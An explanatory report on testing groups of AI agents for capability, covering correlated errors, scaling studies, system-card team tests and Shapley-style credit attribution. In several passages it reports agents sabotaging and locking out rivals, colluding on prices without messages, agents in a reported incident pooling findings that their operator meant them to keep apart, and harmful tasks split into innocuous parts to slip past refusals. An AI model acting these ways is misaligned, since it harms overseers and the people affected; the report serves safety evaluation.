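A group that votes can score lower than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A forecast that assumed the group could answer every question at least one member could answer would have been 14 points too high.

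Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

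Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a modest drop in correlation may not matter much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term remains even if the errors are independent. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the same activity another way, shared errors rose slightly.

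These correlations are large enough to undo much of the benefit of checking. In the ten-step chain, a second agent could check each step. If both agents err 10% of the time and the group repairs every mistake the checker notices, the chain succeeds 90% of the time with independent errors, 71% with a correlation of 0.26, and 65% with a correlation of 0.36. Real success rates could be lower, since Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging fixed claims and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

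Pairwise correlations between models' errors also don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose two teams each have three models, every model is wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the number of models wrong on each question is always odd in the first team and always even in the second, all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first team and on none in the second. Chen proves the general result and finds that it matters in practice. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

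An evaluator therefore needs to count joint failures directly, preferably on open-ended tasks. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none that every model got wrong with them. Diversity does have some value. When Chen matched models for accuracy, a mixed team of three beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

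Counting joint failures usually requires an answer key, which a live network doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues avoid the need for one by asking two models about pairs of statements where exactly one must be true. If both models accept both statements, both are wrong about the false one. This method gives only a minimum count of joint failures, because it can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

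### The weakest link

In a strict weakest-link system, the group is only as good as its worst necessary member, so P = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ). The economist Michael Kremer proposed a less extreme version in 1993. His O-ring production function takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, output is

Y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks, B is the output per worker if everything goes perfectly, and qᵢ is the share of the product's value that remains after worker i's contribution. It has the same form as the chain, but poor work can reduce the value of the result without destroying it.

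If a system's value depends on the product of its agents' quality scores, nine agents at 0.99 and one at 0.5 preserve 46% of the full value. Making one of the strong agents perfect adds less than half a percentage point. Replacing the weak agent with one at 0.9 raises the total to 82%, although average quality rises only from 0.94 to 0.98. An evaluator who tracked the average would see little change, so it is more useful to identify the weakest necessary part and estimate how soon someone could replace it.

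A network can also improve by rearranging the agents it already has. Suppose two agents have ability 0.9, two have ability 0.5, and a pair's ability is the product of its members' abilities. Each mixed pair has ability 0.45, but the two strong agents working together have ability 0.81. In a market where capable agents can choose their partners, the best team could therefore cross a capability threshold without any new or better agents.

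All of these formulas assume that agents perform as well in a group as they do alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do worse when paired. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models were instructed to help other agents and could do so at no disadvantage to themselves, yet groups using OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible collective result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Upgrading a member can therefore make a group perform worse, which is impossible under any of these formulas.

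### A controlled comparison of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025, revised April 2026) is the broadest attempt to fit a predictive formula to real agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with each model working as a single agent and in four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups had an orchestrator, decentralised groups debated, and hybrid groups combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and the systems used about the same number of reasoning tokens (the chunks of text a model produces while thinking) on average.

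The table shows how the four kinds of group did relative to a single agent. A rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, for example, counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Average single-agent score | Change with a group, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
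| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

The structure of the tasks explains the extremes. In the financial tasks, agents could study news, company filings and business operations in parallel before an orchestrator combined the results. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe and moving the ingredients. A group assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about barely necessary steps.

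Kim and colleagues conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent scores more than about 45%. The table fits this loosely, since no benchmark above that level shows a large gain, but only one of the three below it does. The figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the coefficient for the number of agents could easily be zero. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of the two software benchmarks, although each pairing had only 20 tasks. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the threshold as a practical selection rule, not as a universal principle.

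Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, where nobody checked the work, and 4.4 in centralised groups, where an orchestrator did. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less. On average, a single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, centralised groups on 46.3% and independent groups on 37.0%, so the failure rate in independent groups was about 1.2 times that of a single agent. These results are consistent with the arithmetic of checked chains, but an orchestrator also divides and combines the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

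Most of the groups had three or four agents, and the largest had nine, so it would be unsafe to extend the results to a team as large as the 950 agents in Anthropic's enzyme search. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested up to 32 agents on web development tasks and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, while total tokens kept rising. It measured how token use grows with team size, but not whether larger teams could do more.

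### Testing the 45% rule with customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that talked to a simulated customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. Over about 7,950 conversations with six relatively small models, the team never did better than the single agent in the main experiment, and scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the single agent clearly scored below 45%, which is where the rule predicts a gain, the team lost 13 and 22 points.

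The team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools that the database agent used, and only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but didn't rerun the experiment with it. Many team conversations also ran out of budget, but removing the limit at best brought the team level with the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The results also depended on which model played the customer. In one airline case close to the 45% line, the team roughly tied with the single agent, but gained 10 points when a different model played the customer. These results are a good reason to test the rule before applying it in a new setting, but they are weaker evidence against teams in general.

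Yang and Shi also point out that noise in the single agent's scores can make gains seem to shrink as models improve. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's, so a lucky run by the single agent raises the baseline and lowers the apparent gain. If a fifth of the variation in single-agent scores is noise, a graph of gain against baseline will have a slope of −0.2 even if ability has no effect on the gain. To avoid this, they estimated each model's ability from the other two kinds of customer service. The resulting slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is too wide to show whether gains shrink as models improve.

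### Forecasting a threshold crossing

Kim and colleagues' equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. R² compares a set of forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to predict the average score every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. Cross-validation repeatedly fits the equation to part of the data and tests it on the rest. An R² of 0.373 means that the squared error is 37% lower than from guessing the average, but the typical error is only about 21% lower, since √(1 − 0.373) is about 0.79. If scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, the forecasts will typically be off by about 16. A network forecast to score 40% would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50%.

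Nearly all of the equation's predictive power comes from a general capability score for the model, the number of tools in the task and the number of agents. These three alone give an R² of 0.360, so knowing the parts helps somewhat. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated were meant to capture how the parts combine, but adding them and all the interactions between factors has so far raised R² by only 0.013.

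The equation works much better for choosing between architectures, and correctly predicts the best of the five in 87% of held-out configurations. But this only requires the right ranking. If it predicts scores of 30% and 40% for two architectures that actually score 50% and 60%, the ranking is correct, but both predictions fall on the wrong side of a 45% threshold. Forecasting a threshold crossing requires predicting the score itself, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is hard for a benchmark the equation wasn't fitted to.

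Even the equation's ranking of architectures failed on newer models. Kim and colleagues applied the equation to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research benchmark, and it wrongly picked the hybrid group as the best architecture for all three. The three models had the same general capability score, so the equation predicted that each would score 52% alone. They scored 45%, 36% and 34%, while their best groups all scored between 48% and 50%. A model's general score can thus be a poor predictor of even its solo performance on a particular task. Replacing the general score with the model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks raised the R² to 0.413.

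Component scores may be more useful for setting bounds. The ten-step chain at 0.9 succeeds 35% of the time without checks and 90% with two perfectly checked attempts per step, so an evaluator with a 50% threshold can't tell from the component scores alone whether the network exceeds it. If each step succeeded only half the time, the chain would succeed 6% of the time with two checked attempts per step and 73% with five, so an evaluator who assumed two might wrongly rule the task out. For a dangerous task, the evaluator should therefore assume as many attempts as an attacker could make. Even then, the bound holds only for one way of dividing the task, and agents that find a division with easier steps can exceed it.

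## Testing groups of agents, and what tests of single models miss

The scores of a network's components put only loose bounds on what the network can do. Testing the whole group on a task is more direct, but developers still mostly test one agent at a time. Those tests can understate what a group can do, and sometimes overstate it.

### How a group can exceed its members' test results

The simplest reason tests of single models miss what a group can do is that the tests are too short. Evaluators usually stop a test after a fixed number of tokens or hours, and a group may use far more in total. Eighty agents working for 12 hours put in 960 agent-hours, which is 40 days of work for one agent. A longer test of a single agent would reveal much of the missing capability, unless the task has a deadline.

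Agents can also divide the work, so that each can build tools for its own part of the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that all started with the same prompt and came to specialise in finding particular types of software flaw.

Sharing discoveries can help even more. Suppose a task requires m separate discoveries, and each of n agents has a probability p of making any one of them. If the agents work separately, the chance that at least one agent makes all m discoveries is

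P(separate) = 1 − (1 − pᵐ)ⁿ.

If they share everything they find, the group succeeds as long as somebody makes each discovery:

P(shared) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ.

If a task requires three discoveries and an agent has a 10% chance of making each, a single agent succeeds 0.1% of the time. Forty-five separate agents succeed 4.4% of the time, and 45 agents that share their discoveries succeed 97% of the time. Real agents would gain less from sharing, because some discoveries may be beyond all of them and because they may reject one another's findings. One agent with a good memory and 45 times the budget could also reach 97%, so the group's result is not a collective gain under the equal-budget definition. But an evaluator who tested one agent with an ordinary budget would have estimated the chance of success at 0.1%.

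In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately shared their findings, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that outside investigators judged that the agents together reached results they could not have reached alone.

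Agents may also have different tools and permissions. A company might let one agent read confidential files and another publish pages on its website. Together they could leak a file, which neither could do alone. A test of the underlying model with a standard set of tools would not reveal this, because the ability comes from the combination of permissions. People can also split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, and a model that would refuse the whole task may complete every part.

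In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson concludes that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and may have a dangerous capability that none of them has.

### Group tests in system cards

AI developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in these cards. One was the set of basic group tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition that shows more about how agents treat rivals than about what they can do together.

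That count is slightly too low. At least two other Anthropic cards from 2026 have group tests like those for Opus 5: the May card for Claude Opus 4.8 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out a few days after Anderson's post. The card for the older Claude Opus 4.5 also has a multi-agent search test. Anderson is still right that such tests are rare.

The 2026 cards use two benchmarks. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. In ProgramBench, they are given a compiled program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way. The table shows results for teams of equal agents that could message one another.

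| Model and month | Benchmark | Team size | Team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | BrowseComp | 5 | 85.4% against 84.3%, about five times as fast |
| Opus 4.8, May | ProgramBench | 3 | About 1.8 times as fast to the same score |
| Opus 5, July | BrowseComp | 10 | 93.6% against 90.5%, and 5.9 times as fast as one agent with a 10-million-token limit |
| Opus 5, July | ProgramBench | 5 | 2.2 times as fast to the same score |
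| Fable 5.1, September | ProgramBench | 5 | Twice as fast to the same score |

The teams gained mainly in speed, and they used more tokens to do so. Opus 4.8's accuracy gain was about 14 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which could easily be chance. The gain for Opus 5 looks more solid. It is also larger than it seems, because a single agent already answered 90.5% of the questions and the team eliminated about a third of the remaining failures. When a single agent scores this highly, a benchmark leaves little room to measure what a group adds.

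The speed-up also differed greatly between easy and hard questions. Anthropic ranked the BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. On questions that those models always got right, five Opus 4.8 agents were no faster than one. On questions that they got right less than half the time, the team was typically about three times as fast. An evaluator who used mostly easy tasks would conclude that using a team had little benefit.

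The speed figures depend on how Anthropic measured time. In July, Anthropic calculated each agent's working time from its tokens and tool use, and used the longest of these times. In September, it also carried waiting time over from one agent to another whenever they interacted. The later method is stricter, so the fall from 2.2 to 2 on ProgramBench doesn't show that Fable 5.1 works worse in teams than Opus 5.

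None of these group tests measures a dangerous capability. Anthropic lists them under general capabilities, and its assessment of catastrophic risk begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". A group could have a capability relevant to biological weapons or cyberattacks that tests of the single model had not revealed. Anthropic already has the scaffolds for running teams, so it could use them in at least some of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

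### Choosing which groups to test

A set of n agents contains 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, counting single agents as groups. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, and 45 agents form about 35 trillion. The agents in each group can also communicate in many ways, so an evaluator can test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

The number of groups to test falls sharply if some agents are interchangeable. If all 45 agents are copies of one model with the same tools and no memories, groups differ only in size, so there are 45 to test. With three types of agent and 15 copies of each, there are 16³ − 1, or 4,095, combinations. But copies stop being interchangeable once they have different memories or permissions.

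Adding an agent can make a group perform worse, because more agents can mean more conflicting work. An evaluator therefore can't test only the full group and treat its result as the maximum for every smaller one. A reasonable minimum is to test the full group, each agent alone, and the full group with each agent left out in turn. For 45 agents, that makes 91 tests. The tests that leave one agent out also help to divide the credit among the members, as the next section explains.

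To find the strongest group, an evaluator could start with the best single agent and repeatedly add whichever remaining agent helps most. This takes at most 1,035 tests for 45 agents. The search can fail when two agents are useful only in combination, for example when one can find a file and the other has permission to open it. Neither helps when added alone, so the search may never try both. For a dangerous task, it therefore makes sense to list the information, tools and permissions the task needs, and to test the groups that have all of them.

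Each test also needs to be run many times, because 45 agents working on a single job produce only one success or failure between them. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 runs. At 27 million tokens per run, which is what one of Anthropic's groups used, testing one group on one task would take about 2.6 billion tokens. Tasks that produce a count, such as the number of flaws found, give more information per run.

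### Choosing what to compare the group with

A group's score means little without a baseline, and different baselines answer different questions.

| Baseline | What it shows if the group does better |
|---|---|
| The best member, with an ordinary test budget | The ordinary test understated what the group can do |
| The best member, with the group's total tokens | Extra tokens alone do not explain the gain |
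| The same agents working separately, with the same total tokens | Working together adds something |
| One agent with all the group's information and permissions | Wider access alone does not explain the gain |

An evaluator needs only the group's own result to decide whether a network has crossed a threshold for danger, because an attack does the same harm whether it succeeded through teamwork or through using many tokens. The baselines show why the group succeeded, which helps the evaluator predict what other groups could do and choose a safeguard. Limiting token use might help if the gain comes from tokens, while limiting communication might help if it comes from shared discoveries.

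A team and a single agent with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. Anthropic found that teams generally used more tokens than single agents, which often stopped well short of their limits. In the BrowseComp test of Opus 4.8, the team of five won with a limit of 5 million tokens against the single agent's 10 million, but it did not necessarily use fewer tokens. The evaluator has to compare the tokens actually used, or make the single agent continue until it has used as many as the team.

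The baseline agents, which work separately, also need a way to pool their results. If they are looking for flaws, the evaluator can combine their lists and remove duplicates. If the task has one answer, someone has to choose among their attempts, and a poor method of choosing would make teamwork look better than it is.

### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that shows how much the baseline matters. Anthropic gave 45 agents, all running Claude Mythos Preview, the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each submission was valid and new.

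For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which each agent works separately on an assigned part of the code. The coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. A coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41.

The coordinated Mythos Preview group's raw total was almost 13 times that of the independent agents. However, the group also used about four times as many tokens, and it could search anywhere, whereas Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories. About half of the group's finds were outside those directories. The table adjusts for each difference in turn, treating "about half" as exactly half.

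| Comparison | Coordinated group | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finds | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Finds per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Finds per million tokens, core directories only | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on the last measure, which is reasonable because 21 is a small number of finds. If finds occur at random at a steady rate, a count of 21 is compatible with a true average of 13 to 32, or 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. The group's rate is at the very top of that range. However, the calculation counts all of the group's tokens, including those it used outside the core directories, so the group may have searched the core code more efficiently than the table suggests.

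The flaws found outside the core directories still count, because the ability to decide where to search is useful, and anyone who relies on the software would want to know about all 266 flaws. But Anthropic changed two things at once by letting the coordinated agents both communicate and choose where to search. A third group of 45 agents, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would show how much each change contributed. A single agent with all 27 million tokens would be another useful baseline, because the equal-budget definition of collective gain requires that comparison.

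The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common. The independent agents found nine that the coordinated group missed, although the group used four times as many tokens. The group may have missed them because of a real weakness, such as a tendency for agents that read the same forum to follow the same leads. It may also have missed them by chance, since a second run of either method would probably produce a different list. An evaluator would have to repeat both methods several times to learn which vulnerabilities each could find reliably.

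The group was still finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate when Anthropic stopped the run, so the total of 266 depends partly on how long the run lasted. At that rate, the group would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, which is a fairer comparison with the independent agents' 21 than the final total.

Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to outperform uncoordinated searches in future. Anderson argues that this kind of task may already understate the value of coordination. An agent can often find a flaw by reading one piece of code, without help from other agents. In a real attack, it may matter more how much a group can do before the defenders respond and whether it can combine information from different members. If so, a roughly equal cost per find is not evidence that groups add little to cyberattacks in general.

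### Groups that do worse than one informed agent

A second experiment in the same study tested whether agents can combine what they know, using a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that no other agent had, and these decisively favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

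Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority of at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these discussions were of little use. When Anthropic gave one agent all the facts and let it decide alone, accuracy was close to 100%.

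The groups failed even though the members of each group together had all the information they needed. People often fail in the same way, because they talk mainly about what everyone already knows, and a member with unusual evidence gives up once the others seem to agree. A test of single models would have missed both the problem and the improvement in Mythos 5, since one fully informed agent almost always chose correctly whichever model it ran. Developers could therefore release a model that makes existing networks much more capable even though its individual scores have changed little.

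It is less clear whether these groups did worse than their members would have done alone. The agent that scored nearly 100% had every fact, but no group member did. Before the discussion, a member might have chosen the wrong option most of the time, in which case even a poor discussion could have helped. An evaluator can check this by recording each agent's vote before and after the discussion.

Agents also need to know when not to trust one another. In another test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others' reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

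An instruction to trust colleagues more might help an agent on one of these two tests, the hidden profile, but hurt it on the other by making it easier to deceive. A group test in which every member is honest could therefore overstate the capability of an open network, where some members may be unreliable or hostile.

### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

The vulnerability search was easy to divide because one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work. To study a job whose parts depended more on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a web-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five models and three prompts for organising the agents. One prompt simply told them to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive.

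All the games were poor. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. The choice of prompt made little difference. Anthropic therefore compared how the agents had worked, on two measures. The first was the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that the group merged into the main version. The second was code sharing, the extent to which an agent worked on files that other agents had also written.

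Anthropic calculated an agent's code sharing from the proportion of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files in which the agent's own share was larger. If an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. An agent that shared no files with others would score zero.

The share of proposed changes that were merged fell as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared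 work.

The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had mostly learned to avoid interfering with one another, which an evaluator who looked only at merge rates would have mistaken for cooperation. Avoiding interference may be sensible when the parts of a job are separate, but it is less promising when they depend on one another. Better coordination also didn't produce a good game. Measures of how smoothly a group works can help explain a result, but they can't replace a test of the finished product. The experiment also gives no score for a single agent building the same game, so it doesn't show whether the extra agents helped.

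### Copies that make the same choices

Groups of copies of the same model tend to try fewer different things than their size suggests. In an early version of the game experiment, in which all the agents started at once, 18 of 30 gave a new branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have used their messages to choose more varied projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

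An evaluator's choice of models for a test group could affect the results. The team tests in the 2026 system cards used copies of a single model, but a real network may contain several models with different histories, which could make its members' choices more varied. A test with identical copies might therefore understate how widely the network could search. It might also exaggerate some failures. In one run of a job-scheduling experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate sent the system 2.4 million requests, and it accepted only 117 jobs.

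Similar agents can also coordinate without sending messages, which makes it difficult to create an independent baseline. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An evaluator who wants agents to work separately therefore has to isolate everything they can all see or change, not only their messages.

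Most group tests assume that all the agents have the same goal. To test agents with conflicting goals, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell any of them about the other two. In runs of up to four hours, agents from every model tested treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or reached no settlement.

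Agents that were better at the task were not always more cooperative. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first and settled the conflict later. Two networks with identical members could therefore have very different capabilities, depending on whether the agents' owners had given them compatible instructions.

### Getting the best performance from a group

A group of agents may fail a test because nobody organised it well. Evaluators try to avoid this through elicitation, the effort to make a system show its full capability. With a single agent, they adjust the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. With a group, they also have to choose which agent leads, which agents can communicate, how they share their work and when they should stop.

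These choices can affect the result more than the decision to use a group at all. On BrowseComp, the five-agent team running Opus 4.8 beat a single agent by 1.1 points. Anthropic also tested an orchestrator that had no search tools, delegated the work and waited for answers. This arrangement scored 88.5%, 4.2 points above the single agent, but the orchestrator had no token limit, so part of the gain may have come from using more tokens. A test can also make teamwork look worse than it could be, as with the customer-service teams in the previous section, where the orchestrator could not see the other agents' tools.

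An evaluator should therefore try several arrangements, but reporting only the best score would exaggerate the group's ability, because the best score is usually partly luck. One solution is to choose the arrangement using practice tasks and then measure it on new ones. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator may accept some exaggeration, since underestimating the group is the more serious error.

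Safeguards can also lower test scores. Anthropic ran its July group tests on a version of Opus 5 without safety classifiers, the programs that block risky requests. In September it left them on for Fable 5.1, and Opus 5 took over whenever they blocked a turn. This happened at least once in 72% of the runs, although it affected fewer than 1% of all turns. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a comparison between arrangements, not as a measure of what Fable 5.1 can do. A test of the most a group could do should use a version without these classifiers, because an attacker might find a way around them.

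### From small test groups to large networks

Most groups in these tests are much smaller than the networks that companies can already run. Anthropic's enzyme search used almost 12 times as many agents as the largest group in the game experiment and 95 times as many as the largest team on BrowseComp.

The results so far do not justify extrapolating linearly from small groups to large ones. On BrowseComp, five Opus 5 agents were 5.6 times as fast as one agent with a 10-million-token limit. Anthropic measured a speed-up of only 5.9 times with ten agents, whereas a proportional increase would have given about 11. In the game experiment, a test with ten Opus 4.6 agents would have led evaluators to greatly overestimate how well 80 could merge their work.

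Testing only small groups could also lead evaluators to underestimate how capable, and how dangerous, larger ones are. In the earlier example with three discoveries, a group that shared its findings would succeed 7% of the time with five agents, 28% with ten and 97% with 45.

An evaluator can check an extrapolation by testing groups of, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, predicting the score for 80, and then running the group of 80. The evaluator should decide in advance what stays the same as the group grows. Keeping each agent's budget fixed shows what a richer owner could achieve, while keeping the total budget fixed shows whether dividing the same resources among more agents helps. A good prediction at 80 would still apply only to that model and that kind of task. In the hidden-profile test, for example, replacing the members with Mythos 5 raised a group's accuracy from at most 36%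 to about 85% without adding agents.

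## Attributing a group's success to its members

When a group of agents passes a test for a dangerous capability, the evaluator has to find out where the capability comes from. If one member can do the task alone, the developer can restrict that member, but every other network that includes it is also a concern. If the task needs a combination of members, testing models individually will not reveal the capability, but restricting any necessary member may be enough to prevent it.

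Credit can be hard to divide even among three agents. For example, agents A and B might be copies of one model that each solve the same two tasks alone, while agent C solves none alone. A and B together still solve only two tasks, but adding C to either copy or both raises the total to ten. C could be a planner that can't run code, while A and B can run code but plan badly.

### Removing one agent at a time

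The leave-one-out method removes each agent in turn and records how far the group's score falls. If v(S) is the number of tasks that group S solves and N is the full group, agent i's credit is

v(N) − v(N without i).

This gives A 0, B 0 and C 8. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other can take its place. The copies are still important despite their zeros, because C solves nothing if both are removed. The dependence rule for drawing a system's boundary has the same problem with backups.

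This could lead a developer to restrict the wrong part. If the developer disables C, the copies can still solve two tasks, and one of those might be the dangerous one. Disabling both copies leaves the group unable to solve anything.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings that also takes account of what smaller groups can do. The agents join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for the tasks that the group becomes able to do when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

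| Order of joining | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7/3 | 7/3 | 16/3 |

The general formula for n agents is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. (Economists use the same formula to divide a financial system's risk among its banks, as a later section explains.)

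Shapley values add up to the full group's score, which here is ten. An agent's overall value is the sum of its values on each task, so an evaluator can calculate them for each task separately. Across the two easy tasks, A and B get 1 each and C gets 0. Across the eight hard ones, A and B get 4/3 each and C gets 16/3. If the dangerous task is one of the easy ones, C's large overall share is irrelevant.

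Neither method alone is enough to predict what will happen after a restriction. A's Shapley value is 7/3, but removing A loses no tasks while B is present and all ten once B has gone. Leave-one-out correctly measures the loss from the first removal only if the other agents carry on as they did in the test. In a live network, they might find a replacement for C. Before restricting an agent, a developer should test the group that would remain, along with any substitutes that group could find.

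### Credit for pairs of agents

Interaction indices give credit to pairs instead of individuals. The version that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999 builds on the Shapley value. For agents i and j and a group S of other agents, it compares what the pair adds together with what the two add separately:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over every possible S. With three agents, each pair has two cases, the third agent absent or present, and they count equally. For A and C, the quantity is 8 without B and 0 with B, so their index is 4. The index for B and C is also 4. For A and B, the quantity is −2 without C and −10 with C, so their index is −6.

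A positive index means that two agents complement each other, and a negative one means that they can replace each other. The three numbers therefore describe this group much better than the individual scores do, and they suggest cutting communication between C and both copies. They are still averages, however. The 4 for A and C conceals the fact that A adds nothing to C when B is already there. (Synergy in information theory, the subject of the next section, is a related idea that concerns information about an outcome instead of tasks solved.)

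### The number of runs

An exact Shapley calculation needs the score of every possible group. At the 96 runs per group from the previous section, ten agents would take about 98,000 runs for a single task. The calculation is infeasible for forty-five agents unless many of them are interchangeable.

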